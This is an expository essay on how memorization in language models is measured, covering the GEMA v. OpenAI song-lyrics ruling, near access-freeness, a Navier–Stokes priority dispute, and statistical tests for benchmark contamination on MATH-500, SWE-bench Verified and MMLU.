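The court was clearly right about outputs that match a verse or more, and repeated prompting can't explain the match. Errors in the output matter less than OpenAI suggested. With the same chance of guessing each token correctly, a model would get at least 80 of 100 tokens right only about once in two billion attempts. A common source isn't a problem here either, because the words came from the songwriter whichever website OpenAI took them from. It would be a problem for a publisher trying to prove that a model trained on one particular edition.

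The inference is weaker for short passages. OpenAI described the outputs for "36 Grad" and "Männer" as fragments, and the court's sentence about chance covers all nine lyrics but doesn't give the length of either output. The two lines of "36 Grad" in OpenAI's riddle, "36 Grad" and "kein Ventilator" ("no fan"), have two words each. The first is the song's title, which the user supplies, and the second is a reasonable guess for a song about heat. An output that matched only these lines would be poor evidence of memorization, even though the model had trained on the song, but a match of twenty less predictable tokens would be good evidence.

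The court compared the outputs only with the lyrics. A better test for the fragments would use the same prompts for similar German songs released after the training data ended, and count how many words the chatbot got right from the title alone.

The court also concluded that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely. Altered and partial outputs don't establish that, because a model can memorize a chorus and generate a new verse. GEMA said the models had memorized every word and attributed the errors to random sampling. This is possible, and the probabilities the models assigned to the correct tokens would show whether it is true.

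The ruling is not final. An appeal is listed at the Higher Regional Court in Munich under the number 6 U 3662/25 e, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the case as pending there.

### Memorization and legal copying

The Munich judges also held that the memorized lyrics are a reproduction inside the model, which is a legal conclusion as well as a factual one. OpenAI had objected that nobody could point to the part of the model that contained a lyric. The judges answered that an MP3 file is also a copy, although compression discards much of the recording, and that it is enough if the model can generate the lyrics in recognizable form. They cited Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), which argues that memorization happens during training and that outputting the text later is only evidence of it.

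Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that models contain information about their training data but deny that this makes a model a copy. An encrypted file that nobody can open contains all the information in the original, but in their view it arguably isn't a copy. An expert may also be able to reconstruct a file that has been deleted from a hard drive. They think extraction experiments are more like this reconstruction than like opening a PDF, because the experimenter brings knowledge of the text and works hard to recover it. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book.

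They also argue that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A model may have memorized a phone number or a standard licence, which copyright may not protect. An image generator can also draw a recognizable Super Mario in a new pose, which may infringe even though it doesn't reproduce any picture from the training data.

The first argument is weaker against GEMA's evidence than against most experiments, because any user might type a song title. The second is persuasive about liability, but it doesn't settle whether the model copied. A model that recites a phone number from its training data still got the number from there, and a defendant who admits copying can win because the copied material was unprotected.

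Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of measurement in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books on 14 models and found that the amount memorized depends heavily on the book and the model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first *Harry Potter* book so thoroughly that it could generate nearly all of it from the first few words. Such results are useful to a court because neither side's general claim about what models memorize can settle a case about one book. The researchers say their findings don't clearly favour either side. Lemley, Cooper and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *What Copyright Can Learn from Memorization Measurements of Language Models*.

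The two groups disagree less about outputs than about models. Haviv and colleagues agree that an output can be an infringing copy. They want researchers to report how much the prompt revealed about the work, whether the similarity persists across different prompts, and whether a model without access to the work would produce similar outputs.

Careless measurement of memorization can mislead a court. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that current and prospective claimants had asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that counted five-word matches after fine-tuning. In that study, a book divided into 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book. If one output contained "two cups on the table", the method would mark that phrase as memorized everywhere it occurred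 in the book. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as extraction, but does not accept its headline figure of up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper adds that neither memorization nor extraction shows that the output could substitute for buying the book, which is a separate issue in copyright law.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak turned the question of what a model would produce without access into a mathematical standard in 2023. They called it near access-freeness. The idea is that a model's output should be about as likely as it would be from a "safe" model that never had access to the copyrighted work. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, gives the definition. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let safe(y | x) be the same probability for a model trained without the work.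 The model meets the standard at level k if, for every possible output,

log₂ [ p(y | x) / safe(y | x) ] ≤ k

It follows that

P(model's output copies the work) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(safe model's output copies the work)

where "copies" means that the output is substantially similar to the work. If the safe model would write the lighthouse sentence once in a trillion attempts and k is 3, the real model can write it at most eight times in a trillion.

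The fraction in the definition is a likelihood ratio for access, so when k is 1, a single answer can at most double the odds that the model had access.

One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every possible output the lower of its two probabilities, then rescales these so that they add up to 1. If one model has memorized the lighthouse story and the other has never seen it, the story's lower probability will be tiny. The more the two models agree overall, the less rescaling is needed and the smaller k is. If the lower probabilities add up to one half, rescaling doubles them and k is at most 1.

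Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the standard misstates the law. In a passage that Cohen quotes, they point out that someone who copied from the claimant is not excused by the fact that they could have used another source just as well. Suppose a magazine reprinted the 1962 story and the reprint is in the safe model's training data. Both models might then recite the story with the same probability, which would satisfy the formula even though each output was a copy. To prevent this, developers would have to find every reprint and long quotation and keep them all in the same half of the training data. The experiment on deleted passages left near-duplicates behind, which suggests that this would be hard.

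Cohen objects to the standard by proving that a model can meet it and still let a user recover a training text word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so it weakens as the conversation continues. If each answer may be up to twice as probable as under the safe model, a series of 100 answers may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable. A user could therefore extract the dataset a little at a time.

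A single prompt can also be enough if it describes a work's ideas without using any of its wording. Suppose one of the two models always answers such a prompt with the memorized story. The other model was trained on nothing like that story and spreads its probability thinly over a vast number of texts. The memorized story is then the only output with any probability in both models, and rescaling raises it to 100 percent. The formula still holds, but only because k is enormous for that prompt.

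These are constructed cases, and Cohen grants that the standard may give useful protection in many natural settings. He proposes a different guarantee, based on the user's behaviour. It compares the real model with one in a "clean room", trained on nothing that derives from the work, including reprints and adaptations. If a user's way of prompting would produce a copy in the clean room with a probability of at most β, it should produce one from the real model with a probability of at most κ. Someone who asks for a story about fog should be safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover someone who pastes in the 1962 story and asks for more of the same, because they would copy even in the clean room. Cohen shows that training can provide this guarantee if it limits the influence of any one item in the data and the developer has removed duplicates thoroughly.

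### The Navier–Stokes dispute

All these methods compare an output with an existing text. In 2026 mathematicians disputed the origin of an idea, and an idea can pass from one person to another in a single sentence without leaving any shared wording.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Its computer-checked proof, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could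 not have influenced its model.

Both accounts could be largely true, since someone can hear that a method works without seeing any of the work. On a hard problem, that information alone can tell a team which of many approaches to pursue. OpenAI's agents may also have arrived at the method independently, or both groups may have taken it from earlier published research. If experts considered only a few approaches promising, choosing the same one is weak evidence of access, much as a shared phrase is weak evidence of copying between two songwriters who use the same chords.

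Different records would help to test each explanation.

| Possible origin of the method | Records that could confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|
| People at OpenAI heard about it and told the agents | Dated internal messages, and every instruction given to the agents |
| The model learned it from Buckmaster's prompts | His coding-tool sessions, his account's data settings, and the dates and contents of the model's last training data |
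| The agents found it during the run | Logs of the files, web pages and past conversations they could open |
| The agents worked it out | Transcripts showing when the method first appeared and what they had tried before |

The instructions to the agents are probably the most informative evidence. If they named the method, the question is where the person who wrote them got it. If they didn't, and the transcripts show agents abandoning several other approaches first, independent discovery is much more plausible. Exact dates matter because the run took less than four days, so OpenAI could have heard a rumour and produced a proof within a week.

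Buckmaster and Alpöge also need dated records to show what they knew in early September. On 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog that month. Its publication can't establish their earlier knowledge because it came more than two months after OpenAI's proof, but drafts and messages from the summer could.

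OpenAI could also repeat the start of the run many times, with a version of the model that predates Buckmaster's first relevant prompt and with instructions that don't mention the method. If the agents usually chose the same approach, their choice in the original run would be little evidence of a leak. If they almost never did, Buckmaster's account would become more likely, although the agents might still have chosen it by chance in the original run.

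## Testing whether a model has seen a benchmark question

Developers use benchmarks to compare models and judge whether a new training method works. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability.

People use "contamination" to mean that a model trained on the question, that it memorized the answer, or that its score is higher as a result. These claims need different evidence, because a model may train on a question without memorizing the answer, and one that did memorize it might have answered correctly anyway.

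### The partial-prompt test

A common test gives a model the first part of a problem, often 60 percent, and compares the model's continuation with the real ending. Researchers use the same kind of test for books, but benchmark problems are short, so the model may have only a few words left to supply.

The strictest score is exact match, which requires the continuation to begin with the whole ending. A looser score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, ignoring any other words in between. If both texts are the same length,

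ROUGE-L = words in the longest shared series / words in the real ending

Testers often treat a score of 0.75 or more as a sign of memorization.

This invented contest-style math problem has a predictable ending: "A bag holds four red and six blue marbles. Mei draws three at random. The probability that all three are blue is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m + n." The first 80 percent of the text ends at "relatively". A model familiar with such contests could easily supply the remaining seven words without having seen the problem.

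A real problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is much harder to complete. It begins, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and continues, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" Nothing in the opening suggests 2²⁴. A model that wrote 3¹² instead but got the other eight words right would score a ROUGE-L of 8 / 9, or 0.89. Its completion would pass the threshold despite missing the least predictable part, so exact match is the better score here.

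### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the opening of that problem to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The model completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, completed problems exactly.

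| Benchmark | Problems | 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The last two sets are newer than the model, so the contrast between them and MATH-500 when the model had 60 percent of each question's text is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on many of the MATH-500 questions. Given the same share of the text, Llama 3.1 8B exactly completed only 3.8 percent of MATH-500. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American school contest, when it had 80 percent of the text.

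Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model could answer questions correctly after seeing only part of them. Given 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6 percent correctly, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. This is further evidence that Qwen had memorized the questions, but not necessarily the answers, because a model that recalls the rest of a question can then solve it. Changing a number in the recalled part would help show whether it had memorized the answers too, because a model that still gave the old answer would probably be reciting it.

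### Random rewards

The MATH-500 result also cast doubt on some surprising claims about reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards correct answers, making similar attempts more likely. Rulin Shao and others reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Llama gained little or nothing from random rewards.

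Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why random rewards had helped Qwen. The rewards might have helped it retrieve memorized answers, or it might have been good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. To test which was right, they generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5-step and 10-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance collapsed when they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones.

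The researchers concluded that contamination explained the earlier gains. Their experiment does show that random rewards don't improve Qwen's mathematics in general, but long sums differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new. The researchers also had to use graded rewards, because the answers had so many decimal places that the model would hardly ever get one exactly right. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a better control.

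Part of the apparent gain came from prompt formatting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when its prompts included chat formatting, and training largely restored the score it already had without that formatting.

Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could strengthen memorized text. The training algorithm limits how far it reinforces a change in a token's probability, in this case to 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only decreases are limited and random rewards tend to push the probability upwards. This would make a model more confident in answers it already favoured. It may favour an answer because it memorized it, but also because the problem is easy.

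### How often the test is wrong

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured the partial-prompt test's errors on seven models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The known negatives were 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 30 from 2026. All seven models predate the 2026 problems, but three may have seen the 2025 problems, and similar versions of several 2025 problems were online before the contest. Anand therefore also reports the 2026 results separately.

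Before the main experiment, Anand registered four predictions about the test with 60 percent of each problem shown. A "flag" is a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Every model has a higher flag rate with at most 8 words left than with at least 15, and Olmo 3's is at least three times as high | Correct |
| Wording shared with other problems explains at least 30% of flags on MATH-500 | Wrong: it explained 21% |
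| No model exactly completes more than 1 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems | Correct: none completed any |
| After a correction for shared wording, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has more flags on MATH-500 than Olmo 3 | Correct: 19.6% and 6.0% |

To test the second prediction, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. Stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" explained a minority of flags. Anand concludes that more often the ending was predictable from the problem's opening, for instance because the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier.

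The next table shows the share of MATH-500 problems flagged, by how many words remained.

| Model | 8 or fewer | 9 to 14 | 15 to 24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

This decline alone doesn't prove that the flags on short endings are mistakes, since a model that has memorized a problem imperfectly will also reproduce a short ending more easily. The AIME problems are better evidence. With 40 or 60 percent of the problem shown, exact match produced no false positives in 420 attempts (seven models on 60 problems each). With 80 percent shown, its false-positive rate was 8.6 percent, or 6.2 percent on the 2026 problems alone. Many of these problems end in a short request like "Find m + n", which may be all that the model has left to complete.

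ROUGE-L did worse, flagging 2.1 percent of the AIME attempts at 60 percent and 13.1 percent at 80 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the false-positive rate at 60 percent was 6.7 percent (4 of the 60 problems).

Anand puts the upper limit for exact match's false-positive rate at 0.9 percent when a model is shown 40 or 60 percent of a problem. This limit is too low because it treats 420 attempts at the same 60 problems as independent. If one model can predict an ending, others probably can too. With only 60 separate problems, a true rate of about 5 percent could still produce no false positives. AIME problems also tend to be longer than those in MATH-500, so hiding the same share of a problem usually leaves more words to guess.

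Even so, predictable endings can't fully explain the main result from Wu and colleagues. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 exactly. By Anand's count, this cut leaves 8 words or fewer in 178 of the 500. If both studies cut the problems in the same places, the model completed at least 95 problems with longer endings, even if it guessed all 178 short ones correctly.

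Anand recommends showing at most 60 percent of each problem, leaving at least 15 words hidden, preferring exact match, and reporting the false-positive rate on new problems in the same style. Olmo 3's results when shown 80 percent of each problem support these recommendations. It exactly completed 11.0 percent of MATH-500 but also 11.7 percent of the AIME problems, so the MATH-500 rate alone is not good evidence of contamination.

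### Comparing models from different families

Anand tested each model on new problems and also compared different models on the same problem. If models from several families all supply the problem's ending, the ending is probably predictable. If only one does, that model is more likely to have memorized it.

Anand calls a flag specific when a model's ROUGE-L is at least 0.75 and the median for models from other families is below 0.5. Suppose Qwen2.5 scores 1.0 on two problems. On the marble problem, models from other families score 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Their median is 1.0, so the flag isn't specific. On the 2²⁴ problem, they score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their median is 0.2, so the flag is specific.

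With 60 percent of each problem shown, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flags on MATH-500 from 22.6 to 11.4 percent and Olmo 3's from 8.0 to 1.6 percent. The specific rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 9.8 and 12.0 percent at every cut, while its total flags rose from 13.0 to 35.8 percent as the test showed more text. We would expect this if the specific flags reflect memorization and most of the others reflect predictability.

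The comparison can't detect a problem that every family has memorized, because the problem would look predictable. Four of the five models compared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also come from the Qwen line (two Qwen3 models and two distilled models built on Qwen2.5-Math). If they had memorized some of the same problems as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its specific rate would be too low.

### Contamination that the test can miss

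The results for the two distilled models may be false negatives. DeepSeek made these models by further training Qwen2.5-Math models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues had found that one of those Qwen models completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 questions exactly, but Anand found that its distilled version completed only 2.6 percent. The distilled version may have lost the ability to recite the questions but kept any advantage it gained from training on them, or it may have lost both. Anand treats the result only as consistent with a false negative.

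Training a model to act as a chatbot may have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found an exact completion rate of 21.2 percent for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Anand found 8.8 percent for the chat version. Anand also cites work by Han Wang and others in which brief reinforcement learning hid contamination the researchers had deliberately introduced.

Ideally, researchers would check such results against the training data. Olmo 3's data are public but not indexed for searching, so Anand searched the data of its predecessor, OLMo 2. Anand looked for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each problem that was long enough, and found a match for 183 of 346 problems, or 53 percent.

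Olmo 3's flags did not follow this pattern. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose words also appeared in a second collection, of general web text, but 16 of the 163 whose words appeared in neither collection. But Olmo 3's developers had removed copies of MATH problems from the later stages of its training, so OLMo 2's data are a poor guide to what Olmo 3 saw.

### Guessing missing words

Another kind of test removes a word from a question and asks the model to restore it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried this with six models on 513 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They also hid one of the wrong options and asked for its text. They counted a question as contaminated if the model restored the missing word exactly or reproduced at least half of the hidden option. By this standard, an average of 72.5 percent of the questions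 were contaminated.

The 72.5 percent figure is not credible as a rate of memorization. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing from a whole vocabulary, which would find the missing word about once in 50,000 attempts, but the word is rarely hard to guess. Their method removes the longest word, so "Which organelle carries out photosynthesis in plant cells?" would lose "photosynthesis", which many biology students could restore. Wrong options can also be predictable, especially when the others are visible. The researchers would have needed to run the same test on newly written questions to find out how much of the figure was guessing.

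### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because many come from public software projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The project's programmers have already fixed each bug, and their fix, called the gold patch, is public.

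OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could vary its prompts over 15 turns for each problem. A second model judged how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Each tested model reproduced the gold patch or details of the problem description for some problems, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

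Some published examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 received a problem's identification number and part of its description, which was about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the gold patch, which also checks for a missing password, but a programmer might have guessed that. Gemini received only an identification number, yet it described the bug and gave the fix with its line numbers, which is much harder to explain as guessing. But the identification number includes the number of the original GitHub discussion, so Gemini could have learned the connection between the number and the bug from GitHub rather than from the benchmark.

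Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. The gold patch simply deleted those lines, so the quotation shows that Claude had memorized part of the project's older code, not the solution.

For each strong example, OpenAI had another model check that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its prompts, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. These checks matter because an interrogator who knows the answer can steer a model towards it, as OpenAI argued with its riddle about song lyrics in Munich. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and weaker signs of contamination there, and no complete gold patches.

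OpenAI did not report questioning the models in the same way about bugs fixed after the models' training ended, so there is no false-positive rate for this method. SWE-bench Pro isn't a substitute for those bugs, because it may be less contaminated or its fixes may be harder to reproduce.

### Newer bugs as controls

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, did use newer bugs. They took a file, removed the functions that the gold patch had changed, and asked models to rewrite them from the bug description and the rest of the file. They measured how many five-token sequences in the output matched the real solution. The table shows the results for Claude 4 Opus, which had the most overlap on SWE-bench Verified.

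| Source of the problem | Matching five-token runs |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench problems | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer bugs in the same projects | 18.2% |
| Bugs in other popular projects | 13.9% |

Five tokens of code can easily match by chance, so the 18.2 percent for newer bugs is a useful estimate of how much overlap arises without memorizing the solution. The higher overlap on SWE-bench Verified suggests memorization, unless its solutions are more conventional than those for the newer bugs.

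Another of their tests had no such control. They gave models the code just before each repair and found that for 11.7 to 31.6 percent of problems, at least one section of the output matched the gold patch exactly. Some repairs change only a line or two, so a model could match them without having seen them, just as it could complete a mathematics problem with three words left.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) checked for memorization by comparing models' successful solutions with the reference solutions on two kinds of task, restructuring code and writing tests. It found no pattern of verbatim copying, so the models probably didn't succeed by reciting the reference solutions. But a model could still have remembered the idea behind a solution and written it differently.

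Longer programs can provide stronger evidence. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked 13 models to build 186 complete software projects from written specifications, then measured the share of 12-token runs in each result that also appeared in the original project. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50 percent on 30 projects and 75 percent on 13, with a maximum of 98 percent. Eight of the other models never exceeded 50 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 15 percent. This works like Anand's comparison between families. All the models had the same specifications, so if the specifications had determined the code, the other models should have produced it too.

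### Whether the score was inflated

In the same experiment, recalling code did not clearly help models solve projects. For the three models with the most overlap, success rates on projects with more than 50 percent overlap were 0.6 percentage points lower, 5.3 points higher and 9.6 points higher than on their other projects. But each model had only 24 to 30 of these high-overlap projects, too few to measure a ten-point difference reliably. The projects may also have differed in difficulty. If the ones a model remembered were harder, memorization could have raised its score without making its success rate on them higher than on the others.

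Some published estimates of score inflation are calculated rather than measured. Reddy M and Karmakar report that contamination added about 4 percentage points to MMLU scores. They calculated this by multiplying a reported accuracy of 74 percent by the 13.8 percent of questions they found online, and then by a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing a contaminated model with a clean one. They also reworded 100 questions and found that average accuracy fell by 7.0 points when the new wording referred to key subjects indirectly. The indirect wording may have made the questions harder, and they had no new questions to reword in the same way for comparison.

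Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) included that kind of control in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug descriptions, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting parts of the code, but kept the bugs the same. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8 to 35.6 percent, and the other three models' rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The model with the largest drop was tested only on 300 problems with the strongest signs of contamination.

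They then disguised 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini. Its success rate was 17.27 percent (19 problems) both before and after, which suggests that the disguise itself hadn't made the problems harder. However, a test this small could easily miss a drop like the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the model had lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportion here would be only four or five problems.

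Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the descriptions made little difference. The models may therefore have relied on their knowledge of well-known projects rather than on memorized solutions. A programmer who has used Django, one of the projects, for years would also work more slowly if somebody renamed everything in it. On one Django problem, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but submitted the same fix both times.

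Memorized details matter when a problem can't be solved from its description. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had identified as almost impossible, such as the one that required the parameter name "edit_only". If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 only because it remembered such details, memorization added 6.2 percentage points to its score.

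## Testing a whole benchmark for contamination

Partial-prompt tests, which check whether a model can finish a question from its opening, miss questions that the model trained on but can't recite. Training may still have led the model to assign those questions a slightly higher probability. The difference is nearly useless as evidence for a single question, but auditors can pool the differences across a benchmark.

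Suppose researchers score each question by the probability the model assigns to it, and questions from the training data score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than others. Given one question from the training data and one from outside it, choosing the higher-scoring question would identify the training question only about 53 percent of the time. But with 2,000 questions of each kind, chance alone would produce an average difference this large only about once in 1,300 comparisons.

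Pooling also makes any other difference between the two groups easier to detect. If the non-members are newer or harder, a large sample will reveal that just as reliably, and the result will look like contamination.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method classifies a text as a member if the model gives it a high enough probability, but this flags many predictable texts that the model never trained on. Other methods correct for predictability by comparing the text's probability with that of slightly altered versions, or with the probability a second model gives it. Min-K% Prob uses only the text's least probable tokens, where predictability raises the probability least.

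In an early test on Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance, but the members dated from before 2023 and the non-members from later. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, repeated the test with non-members that the builders of the training collection had set aside from the same pool of articles as the members. The AUC fell to about 0.5. They then compared the set-aside articles with the later ones, neither of which the models had trained on. The AUC was again about 0.7, so Min-K% Prob had been detecting the age of the articles.

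Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five membership inference methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters. When members and non-members came from the same sources, the AUC stayed below 0.6 for everything except computer code, where it reached about 0.72. One reason for the low scores is that developers usually train a model only about once on each document in a very large collection. The methods worked better on models trained on the same data several times.

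Another reason is that non-members are rarely entirely new. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9 percent of those in the code non-members. Conversely, when Duan and colleagues made near-copies of members by changing a tiny fraction of the tokens, the methods confidently classified them as non-members.

Better methods help somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) used one of the strongest, which requires training many reference models for comparison. It could detect members of the training data, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only when it pools many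 documents.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) looks for traces of the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. A model trained on the published file may have learned that order. If the order is random, a model that never trained on the file should assign it no higher probability, on average, than any other order.

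The simplest version compares the probability the model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to many shuffled orders. The p-value formula is the same as for matched controls, with the shuffled orders as the controls. The false-positive rate is known because the published order was chosen at random, as with a randomly chosen canary string.

This version needs a very large number of shuffles, and therefore a lot of computing, to produce a very small p-value. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions and shuffle only within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether these differences are above zero on average.

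To measure the test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test missed them. The seven that appeared at least 10 times had p-values below one in ten billion. In another experiment, the test detected some benchmarks that appeared twice but became reliable only at around four copies.

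They also tested four public models on popular benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. About 30 tests of clean models would produce at least one p-value this small about 3 percent of the time, so the researchers treat the result as borderline.

The test's main assumption is that the published order is random, but many benchmark files are not in random order. They may number their questions or put similar ones together, which makes the published order more probable even for a model that never trained on them. The test flagged 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, for at least one of two models that could not have trained on it. One was GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, and the other had trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues dropped those files and found mild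 signs of contamination in the rest for Llama 2 and Mistral, but no longer claimed a guaranteed false-positive rate. They ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before release and say they did so.

This assumption matters for interpreting *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tested except one version of Google's Gemma. Widespread contamination could explain this result, but so could files in a non-random order. Testing a model older than the benchmarks would help separate the two explanations.

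The order test also misses contamination that doesn't preserve the order of the questions. If a model learned every question from web pages that each discuss only one, that training would not make it assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference compares a suspect set of texts with a held-out set that the model can't have seen. Maini and colleagues propose it for authors who suspect that a developer trained on their work. A novelist could compare the published chapters of a book with unpublished drafts. Other researchers have since applied the method to benchmarks.

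Their method starts with 52 membership inference scores, many of which are close variants of each other. No single score works on every kind of text, so the researchers use half of the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates the suspect set from the held-out set. They then apply that combination to the other half and test whether the suspect texts still look more like training data. Using separate halves keeps them from mistaking a chance pattern in the first half for a real difference.

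They repeat this with ten random splits and combine the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The method flags the suspect set if the result is below 0.1. Ten p-values of 0.01 give 0.096, which is just low enough for a flag, while a single p-value of 0.1 or more prevents one. Because every split must have a low p-value, false positives are less likely than the threshold of 0.1 suggests.

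Dataset inference correctly identified the training text in all 20 parts of the Pythia models' training collection, which include Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. It gave no false positives when comparing two held-out sets. It needed only about 100 texts for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all 20.

These results depend on the suspect and held-out texts coming from the same distribution, so that they differ only in whether the model could have trained on them. Questions that a benchmark maker withheld at random meet this condition, but a novelist's drafts may not, because editing usually changes a book's style before publication. The held-out texts must also have stayed private, and the auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each text.

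Later methods don't need probabilities. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), an auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and observes how much its answers change on the rest. The answers change more if the model originally trained on the dataset. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also uses only outputs, but its method fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples.

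### ConStat

Training on a benchmark may not raise a model's score on it, and people who use benchmark scores mostly care whether a score is too high. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore defines contamination by its effect: a model is contaminated if its score is higher than its performance on a similar reference benchmark predicts.

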